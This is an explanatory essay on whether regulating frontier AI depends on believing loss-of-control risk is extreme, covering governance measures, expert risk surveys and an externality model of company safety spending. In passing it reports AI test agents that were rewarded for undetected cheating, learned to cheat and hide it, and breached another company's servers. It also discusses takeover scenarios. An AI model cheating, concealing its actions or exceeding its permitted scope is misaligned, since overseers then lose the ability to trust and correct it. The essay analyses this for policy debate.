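# Does governing frontier AI now require accepting that loss-of-control risk is extreme?

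## What would it mean to accept that loss-of-control risk is extreme?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Governments are deciding what rules those companies should follow, and much of the argument is about the fear that AI could escape human control and destroy civilisation. People who share this fear tend to want strict rules, while people who find it far-fetched often want none. Whether the case for rules requires sharing the fear depends on which rules are proposed, what "loss of control" covers, and what someone means by calling the risk extreme.

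### What frontier developers do, and what governing them could involve

A frontier developer trains a model instead of writing out instructions for it. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, a neural network processes enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections to reduce errors. Later stages refine the result. The developer then sells access to the model, increasingly as agents that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed.

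*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to treat frontier models as a distinct regulatory problem. First, nobody specifies a model's abilities in advance, so its developer has to discover them by testing, which misses some. Second, a company cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release. Third, a model's abilities can spread quickly into other hands. The paper also counts a model as "frontier" only if it could pose severe risks to public safety. A definition based on capability alone leaves open how dangerous the models are, which is the point in dispute.

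"Governance" covers a wide range of measures, from lighter to heavier:

| Measure | What it asks of a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish how it tests its models and what it will do if one proves dangerous |
| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities when something goes wrong, and protect staff who speak up |
| Testing and audit | Check each model for dangerous abilities and let outsiders verify the results |
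| Liability | Pay for the harm its models cause |
| Licensing | Get permission before releasing a model, or before training one |
| Shutdown powers | Keep the means to switch a system off, and use them on a government's order |
| Pacing | Deliberately slow development so that safety work can keep up |
| Pause or ban | Stop building more capable models for a time, or never build superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) |

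The order is approximate. Liability doesn't prohibit anything, but one large judgment could cost a company more than years of audits. Liability also deters too little when a developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it causes. A licensing requirement can be a formality or close to a ban, depending on the licence's conditions.

By late 2026, members of the United States Congress had proposed both light and strict measures for governing AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes one bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting and another that would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes a third that would ban superintelligence permanently. Because these measures differ so much, knowing that someone is for or against "governing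 AI" tells us very little unless we know which measure they mean.

### Loss of control and the failures that resemble it

Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues describe regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". They say loss of control would require a system that has the abilities to defeat oversight, tends to use them that way, and has been deployed with enough access to do serious damage. In evidence published before December 2025, they found early signs of such abilities in laboratory tests, but not at the level required.

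Misuse and accidents are more common than loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, as when a fraudster generates fake messages or a state-backed group automates a cyberattack. That person controls the system throughout. In an accident, nobody needs to intend harm. A model invents a fact or writes faulty code, someone relies on it, and damage follows.

In an unauthorised action, an AI agent exceeds its permitted scope, but people can still stop it and repair the damage. Journalists tend to say that such an agent has "gone rogue", which The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* explains as acting beyond the assigned task. The July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing is an example. The classes can overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might deliberately direct a system to undermine human control. That would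 begin as misuse and end as loss of control.

Official definitions of loss of control differ. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require that loss to last. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, cite a US Senate bill with a broader definition that includes any system operating beyond the scope its operators intended. Read literally, that definition would cover the Hugging Face breach.

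Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose grading loss-of-control events by their severity and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction. They worry partly that using the term loosely will cause false alarms, which would lead people to dismiss warnings about real loss of control.

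Loss of control has already happened under the broadest definition, and everyone survived. Under the strictest, it has never happened and could happen only once. It is therefore fair to worry about arguments that switch between the two definitions, because they combine the frequency of the small events with the severity of the large one.

The severity of a risk should be described separately from its cause. A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm that humanity survives, such as mass deaths or damage in the billions. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of permanent and severe disempowerment. Loss of control could lead to either kind of harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases where people regain control at extreme cost from cases where they never regain it, and adds that permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, since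 humanity might survive but be marginalized. Misuse could also be catastrophic if someone used AI to make and release a pathogen, even if the AI stayed under human control.

### Three meanings of "extreme"

Someone who calls a risk extreme may mean that the outcome would be very severe, that it is very probable, or both. Suppose a dam stands above a town of 100,000 people and engineers put the chance of collapse at 1 in 10,000 a year. A collapse would be a disaster, but the chance of one over fifty years is only about half of one per cent. A resident who calls the risk extreme therefore does not contradict a neighbour who expects the dam to hold.

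Bengio and colleagues apply "extreme" to severity when they describe loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Accepting this claim about severity commits a person to very little, because a strict definition of loss of control already includes it. The disagreement is about probability, which people in the field often express as "p(doom)", a personal estimate of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. These estimates differ so widely that decision-makers face deep uncertainty, meaning that they cannot agree on the probabilities.

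There is no fixed point at which a risk becomes "very probable". An event with a 10 per cent chance will probably not happen, but most people would call a 10 per cent chance of human extinction extreme.

The probability of losing control also depends on what people do to prevent it. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ..." and by the societies that govern it, and that the right choices could make the risks very small. Estimates should therefore state their assumptions, because a low estimate that assumes good regulation is not an argument against that regulation.

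### The argument from extreme risk

The ambiguity began to matter politically in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, citing the Hugging Face breach. By 14 September, Coxon's posts had drawn more than 170 million views (The Straits Times, *Are we losing control of AI?*). That day President Trump rejected new guardrails and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for the rising concern. A week later Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, told readers to worry instead about humans using AI to hurt other humans.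 Congress had meanwhile returned from recess with little agreement on whether to intervene (eNCA, *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act*, 2026).

Much of this exchange took for granted that the odds of catastrophe would settle what the law should be. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Rules for frontier developers are costly. They slow useful innovation and may hand the lead to less careful companies or countries.
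2. Costs of that size are worth paying only to avert a danger of comparable size.
3. Loss of control is the only danger from frontier AI that could be so large. Other harms are tolerable, or existing law already deals with them.
4. Loss of control outweighs the costs only if it is extreme, in the sense of being both catastrophic and probable.
5. So governance now is justified only if loss-of-control risk is extreme.

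Each of the premises is worth taking seriously. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, grant that overly strict rules could drive development to places with less oversight and delay real benefits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for rules aimed at large developers but notes that many foreseeable misuses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal.

The case that governing frontier AI requires accepting extreme loss-of-control risk depends mostly on the premise that loss of control is the only danger worth regulating for, which people at opposite ends of the debate accept. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) wants an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. He judges lighter rules only by how much they reduce the risk of extinction, and rates compulsory publication of safety frameworks "only a minor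 win". That test makes sense for someone trying to prevent extinction, but a rule that stopped a wave of cyberattacks without reducing extinction risk would score zero on it.

Showing that predictions of extreme AI risk are hype would remove the justification for regulation only if there were no other. Some opponents of regulation also assume there is none. They dismiss the predictions as marketing, or as a bid for rules that suit the largest companies. The Straits Times reports both charges, and TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reports the second. These opponents reason that if the predictions are hype, the rules are no longer justified.

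Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a pause and a ban, based his Senate speech of 2 December mainly on warnings of extinction, but he also compared AI companies with a restaurant that makes its customers sick, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The comparison gives a reason to regulate that doesn't depend on extinction risk, since a health department can close a restaurant for making people sick.

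The alternative is to ask what one would have to believe to support each measure. Supporting incident reporting requires believing only that incidents happen and that companies have reasons to keep quiet about them. The case for liability rests on externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision. They make the social cost of a company's decision, meaning the cost to everyone including the company, larger than what the company itself pays, whether or not anybody ever builds a superintelligence. Testing before release can be justified by uncertainty about the harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a regulator who is unsure of the social cost and cannot observe what developers privately expect. They derive a policy in which the regulator chooses between immediate release and a controlled trial, then uses the trial's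 results to decide on public release. Their argument starts from uncertainty and disagreement about the harm and does not need to assume that harm is probable.

The claim that rules are burdensome also weakens when each rule is considered separately. Winter and Bullock argue that some measures would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, and a smaller risk can justify a less burdensome measure. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, offers a useful test for any proposal, which is to ask where the risk attaches and whether the rule acts at that point.

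Opponents also have arguments that would hold even if the risk were extreme. One concerns what rules can achieve. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers rules for the domestic use of AI broadly feasible and already under way, but doubts that traditional regulation can do much about development at the global frontier.

Measures towards the heavy end of the table require more demanding premises, and people who believe in the danger can still disagree about them. Amodei takes the danger seriously enough to slow his own company, yet he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. They disagree about how long it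 will take to make superintelligence safe and whether a country can slow down alone for that long.

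## How far apart are the experts on AI catastrophe, and what do they disagree about?

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent alarmed many people, but AI researchers had been giving similar figures in surveys for years. In the same surveys, some researchers think an existential catastrophe is practically impossible and others think it more likely than not. Part of this gap arises because the survey questions differ in the harm they describe and the time frame they cover.

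### What researchers answer

The most quoted survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest round in September 2026, from answers it collected in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

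The central question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less, and another quarter answered 25 per cent or more. He takes this as a sign that outsiders have no consensus to defer to.

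The median doubled in a year, from 5 per cent in the 2023 round. The mean hardly moved from the 16.2 per cent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and Grace (2022), who leads the survey, had already noticed that the median sat close to the divide between 5 and 10 per cent. A small shift in opinion is enough to move it from one to the other. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers have become twice as worried.

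People who quote the result often leave out half of the question. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he described researchers' median view as roughly a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all". The question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over their lives, so the figure for extinction alone could be much lower.

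Other surveys have asked about different harms:

- IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, whom two research groups at MIT questioned in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. It also cites a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events.
- Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a project in which AI systems themselves make the forecasts.
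- Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* covers a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026.
- Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

| Who answered | Harm | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |
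| FRI tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| MIT panel | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |
| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 and 2050 | Under 0.5% and under 5% |
| Cybernews respondents | Catastrophe caused by AI | This century | Over four in ten said at least 10% |
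| Svenska Dagbladet respondents | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future | 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some declined to estimate |

Bengio and colleagues called the likelihood of loss of control uncertain. FRI has since asked experts and forecasters about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. A Bloomberg article that drew on this polling, which Insider.gr republished in Greek, concluded that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are still disturbingly high.

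### Why the figures move so much

The experts' estimates depend most on which harm they were asked about. The MIT panel and the AI forecasters both looked ahead to 2030, and their figures are compatible despite appearing to conflict, because the harms differ in scale. A severe cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone, while a billion deaths would exceed the toll of any disaster in recorded history.

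The estimates also depend on the period they cover, which is easy to misreport. Hubinger said "within the next decade", but a summary above the Los Angeles Times article changed this to "this decade", which cuts the period by more than half. The AI Impacts question sets no deadline, so a researcher who expects dangerous AI in the twenty-second century could answer 50 per cent and still consider the next ten years safe.

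Small changes in wording can shift people's answers in ways that are hard to defend logically. In the 2022 survey, researchers who were asked about extinction or disempowerment from a failure to control AI gave a median of 10 per cent. Those asked about AI in general gave 5 per cent, although that question also covers failures of control. Grace suggests this may only reflect different people answering each version, with the median again near the divide.

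The effect on dates is larger. In the latest round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines are as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 as the equivalent year for when every occupation could be automated, although the two events are nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a gap of more than 69 years between similar questions in the previous round.

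The choice of respondents matters as much as the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to people attending a talk at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was about 50 per cent, ten times the median among researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the gap to a combination of who chose to attend, the added word "unimpeded" to describe AI development, and two years of progress between the surveys.

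AI Impacts avoids the worst of this problem by inviting everyone who published at certain venues, but nine in ten did not take part. One of them was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he had declined an earlier round because many questions took the perspective of people who already fear extinction. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

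The AI Impacts sample may also be biased in the other direction. Frontier companies now publish less at the venues it draws on, so their researchers are probably under-represented, and some of them are very worried. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more. Both gave interviews to Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits its interviewees are not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and many belonged to safety teams. Their estimates are evidence that such views exist inside the companies, but they don't measure how common those views are.

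Researchers who give a high estimate may still worry more about other harms than about extinction. When AI Impacts asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83 per cent of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. The samples differ, but the results are consistent with researchers regarding extinction as possible and other harms as more pressing.

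Estimates attributed to famous people deserve the most caution. *We're all going to die?* gives the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as 10 to 20 per cent, while *On AI Doom* gives it as 50 per cent. Harford quotes him calling 10 per cent "not unreasonable" and adding that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. The same lists put Dario Amodei at up to 25 per cent, but he was describing the chance of a "really, really bad outcome", which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

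### The reasons behind the numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are at the top of the range. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim that leaves open when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive. They argue that developers can't choose or inspect the goals their models acquire in training, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no chance to try again. Scher likewise limits the claim to superintelligence built "with our current methods and our current understanding". On this view, the probability of doom falls only if the methods improve or nobody builds superintelligence.

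Hubinger shares much of this reasoning but not the near-certainty. He leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and he has complained that his employer has no plan for solving the problem. Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board, worries about a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Amodei's 25 per cent is partly a forecast of how companies and governments will behave, since he thinks their choices decide the outcome.

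Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject attempts to estimate the probability of existential risk from AI. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a powerful technology like electricity or the internet, which will change the world as fast as people and institutions adopt it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that these estimates make vague fears look more precise than they are. They object that no validated method supports the estimates, but they don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, is far more worried about existential risk than they are, but she says in *Science and speculation* (2026) that she had more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her fears did.

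This criticism gives no reason to think the risk is low, because if nobody can estimate the probability reliably, a confident estimate of 0.1 per cent is as poorly supported as one of 50 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for expecting less danger therefore has to rest on their account of how technologies spread.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks the fear of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get most of their information through AI. He assumes that people will control AI and worries about who they will be.

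In a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have spent their careers disputing predictions of environmental apocalypse are sceptical of p(doom) for similar reasons, but accept that AI could contribute to catastrophes that humanity would survive. They use a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to show the problem with making extinction the standard. They say RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

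The essay is less convincing when it dismisses misalignment, the concern that an AI system's behaviour departs from what people intend. The writers call the idea incoherent because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website. But these are two different problems, misuse and unauthorised action, and each is easy to define. The writers also doubt that AI systems are conscious or act of their own volition, but loss of control requires neither, and they themselves say that software need not be self-aware to do terrible damage.

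### Three points of disagreement

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, offers a way to locate these disputes. It breaks the argument for doom into two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen. A scientific barrier could stop AI from becoming so powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful systems do arrive, their goals could give them no reason to destroy us, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

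Estimates of p(doom) vary so widely because moderate disagreements about each safeguard multiply. Suppose that doom requires all four safeguards to fail. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance of working, even if the others fail, puts the chance of doom at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance gets 0.16 per cent, and someone who gives each a 20 per cent chance gets 41 per cent, which is about 250 times as high. Arguing about one of the safeguards is therefore more useful than arguing about the total.

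**How fast will AI improve?** The people who expect disaster soonest predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects it in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Most people in the AI safety community still think the extreme risks are a few years away.

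The best recent evidence comes from METR, which sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks. In its report of 5 November 2026, METR concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR measured this by scores on well-specified tests, which may overstate the abilities of systems that do worse on open-ended research. Anthropic also withheld the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Cotra and a sceptic of the intelligence explosion both said the public should want more evidence than this.

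*AI 2027*, a piece in the newsletter From the New World attacking Kokotajlo's scenario, predicts the opposite. It argues that every major field of research eventually reaches diminishing returns, so progress follows an S-shaped curve, and that basic AI research is already getting harder. History supports this general pattern, but the curve could flatten well above human ability or below it, and the piece doesn't establish which. Many researchers do expect an obstacle. In the Cybernews poll, more than half thought human-level general AI would need a technological breakthrough, and 69.6 per cent thought superintelligence would.

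**Will control keep up with capability?** Both camps can cite the Hugging Face breach. The Breakthrough writers attribute it to ordinary engineering failure. They say training rewarded the agents for undetected cheating, which taught them to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and huge computing budgets in a poorly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The writers compare such tests to test flights, which push a prototype until something breaks so that the commercial aircraft will be safe. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards.

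Someone who shares Hubinger's fears could accept that whole explanation and draw the opposite conclusion. If training rewards whatever the supervisors fail to notice, more capable systems will be harder to supervise, because they will find more ways to avoid notice. The test-flight comparison also works only if a failed test stays contained, and this one reached another company's servers. People could stop those agents and repair the damage, so the breach doesn't show which side is right. The two sides disagree about whether people could do the same with much more capable agents.

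Experts disagree about how much the physical world would slow an AI down. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems, and that any intelligent system needs observation and experiment to learn about the world, so even a brilliant AI would have to wait for laboratory results. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that his argument needs only the common-sense claim that newer models are more intelligent than older ones and will at some point surpass people. That answers the objection that intelligence can't be compared, but it doesn't show how quickly a more intelligent AI could gain physical power, which is where Pinker's point about experiments is strongest.

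Cotra expects the conversion to be quick, and says that systems emerging from a feedback loop in AI research could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The Breakthrough writers reply to such claims by asking how this would actually happen. RAND considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing potent greenhouse gases on a vast scale. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly commandeer so much industry couldn't build more warheads instead. They are right that RAND's conclusions about gases and warheads are hard to reconcile, but RAND may have either overrated the danger from gases or underrated the danger from warheads.

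Jacob Coxon's explanation had a similar gap. Asked how AI would end humanity, he mentioned a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. Either could be catastrophic, but killing everyone would take many further steps, and people would resist at each one. Those who think an AI would meet strong resistance see the missing steps as the weakness of the whole argument. Others, who expect little resistance, reply that nobody can list a more intelligent opponent's moves in advance.

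### Views on risk do not determine views on rules

These estimates only loosely predict what people want governments to do. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years: 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. In the same survey, 51 per cent put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. If the same mix of people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent of researchers put the chance that high and still preferred the current pace or a faster one.

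The Cybernews poll points to the reverse combination. About 55 per cent of its respondents wanted to slow the most powerful models or suspend their development for a time, but fewer than half gave a catastrophe this century odds of at least 10 per cent. Some of those who wanted to slow down must therefore have thought the danger smaller than that. The sample is small, but it agrees with what commentators say about their own views:

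| | Wants government action on frontier AI | Opposes or distrusts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes existential risk seriously** | Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*; Amodei | Nathan Sears, in part |
| **Doubts it** | GZERO Media; Breakthrough Journal | From the New World |

The top left-hand cell holds the familiar position. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies warned of a "real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing development. This is a modest request from people so worried, since it leaves open whether to use those tools. Amodei belongs in this cell too, although he rejects a pause.

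From the New World treats the extinction scenario in *AI 2027* as absurd and opposes existing AI rules, which it sees as a tax that protects large companies. It cites an estimate that a single federal reporting rule could require up to 1,140 hours of compliance work from a business. Taking the extinction scenario seriously would not remove this objection, because the rule would require the same hours, but it would change how much safety those hours might provide.

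The most important group for the argument from extreme risk is people who doubt AI will cause extinction but still want rules. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* tells readers to keep saving for retirement. It then lists reasons to regulate: Iran used Anthropic's AI to attack American ships, China used it to watch its Uyghur minority, and hackers can exploit weaknesses in ageing code more easily than before. It calls for "anxiety and regulation—not bunkers". The Breakthrough writers are less specific. They say governments must account for the real risks, and they expect the necessary measures to be less sweeping than either people who predict catastrophe or their critics suppose.

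Narayanan and Kapoor are close to this cell. They object to costly policies that rest on disputed probabilities, and prefer policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible. They also want a "big tent" safety movement that isn't centred on superintelligence. LeCun is harder to place, because a fear of centralised control could lead someone to support rules against monopoly or to oppose licences that only the largest companies can afford.

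The remaining cell has the fewest clear examples. Sears, a political scientist who died in 2023, counted AI among the threats to human survival but argued that treating such threats as national security matters can make them worse. *We're all going to die?* describes his alternative, "existential security", which starts from the fact that each state's survival depends on what the others do. He fits the cell only partly, because he distrusted one kind of government response but wanted another. Someone could consistently hold the full position by believing that AI might destroy humanity and that a government controlling it would be more dangerous than competing companies.

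## Why would a company take more risk than the public wants if its AI stays under control?

People who doubt that AI will cause extinction but still want rules for frontier developers need a reason that holds even if AI stays under control. The usual reason is that a company weighs safety spending against the losses it would itself suffer in an accident. If most of the harm would fall on other people, the company spends less on safety than those people would like. Competition between developers can make this worse, as can the difficulty of judging a model's safety from outside the company.

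### Safety work that pays for society but not for the company

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pay for some safety work this year, such as extra testing or closer monitoring of its agents. If it cares only about expected profit, it will pay when

C < d × q × K

where C is the cost of the work, d is the amount by which the work reduces this year's chance of an accident, q is the chance that a court holds the company liable, and K is the most the company can lose. Society, which includes the company, is better off with the work when

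C < d × H

where H is the harm the accident would do to everyone.

In an invented example, an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and $300 million of safety work would cut the chance of one this year from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The company can lose at most $20 billion, and courts would hold it liable half the time.

| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss if the accident happens | 0.5 × $20 billion = $10 billion | $100 billion |
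| Expected saving from the safety work | 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million | 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion |
| Cost of the safety work | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net gain | −$200 million | +$700 million |

The company turns the work down, although society would gain $700 million from it. Its managers need not be reckless or misinformed, and they may agree with the public about every probability. They would also reject any other measure with the same effect that cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

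The calculation assumes only a chance of serious harm, most of it to other people, and a company that would not pay for all of it. It does not assume superintelligence or an AI system that acts against anyone's wishes. The harm could come from faulty code that spreads through the banking system, or from criminals who use a model to attack hospitals. Economists have long made the same argument about pollution.

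Uncertain liability and limited wealth contribute to the gap. If courts were sure to hold the company liable but it could still lose only $20 billion, the work would save it $200 million, and it would still refuse to do it. If the company could pay the full $100 billion but courts held it liable only half the time, the work would save it $500 million, and it would do it. When a company can pay for an accident in full, only uncertain liability contributes to the gap. The gap is therefore likely to be widest for rare accidents that do more harm than the company could pay for.

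The $20 billion limit is low for the largest developers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. A company that rich would do the $300 million of work in the example. It would still refuse a $600 million version, which society would want, and it could not pay for a trillion-dollar accident. The cost itself is not much of an obstacle. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure is nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $300 million is about three days' worth.

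### Reputation and public benefits

An accident can cost a company far more than a court would award, because customers leave and investors sell. Suppose that in the example customers left after every accident, so the company lost its full $20 billion whether or not a court found it liable. The safety work would then save the company $200 million, which is still less than the work costs.

The objection is stronger for a more valuable company, which has more to lose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. If an accident cut that by 5 per cent, shareholders would lose $100 billion. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of such a loss is worth $1 billion to them, so they would want the company to do the work.

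This protection depends on people tracing the harm to the company that caused it. It is weak for harms with many contributors, such as the spread of false information, and customers may also blame the wrong developer. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which warns that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation. A careless developer would then share the reputational damage from its accident with its rivals.

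AI also has large benefits for people who never pay for it. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) claims that security teams used its Claude models to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, including open-source code that much of the internet runs on. It also says the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude to write its reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. Anthropic is reporting on its own achievements, but benefits of this kind are plausible, and they mean that a developer may do too little as well as too much.

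Suppose a model has the example's 2 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion accident. The expected harm is $2 billion, of which the developer expects to bear $200 million. If the model would earn the developer $500 million and bring the public $1 billion in benefits, the developer releases it and society loses a net $500 million. If a different model with the same risk would earn only $150 million but bring the public $3 billion in benefits, the developer holds it back, although society would have gained more than $1 billion.

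These benefits don't weaken the case for safety work that leaves them intact. In the first example, the $300 million of work is worth doing however useful the model is. But if the work also delays the model's release, and the public loses more than $700 million in benefits as a result, society is better off without it. The externality argument therefore supports some safety measures much more strongly than others, and a subsidy may sometimes be a better response than a restriction.

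### The race to be first

A developer whose managers care about strangers might do the $300 million of work anyway and accept the loss. Competition makes that harder, because a company that slows down to be careful may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down.

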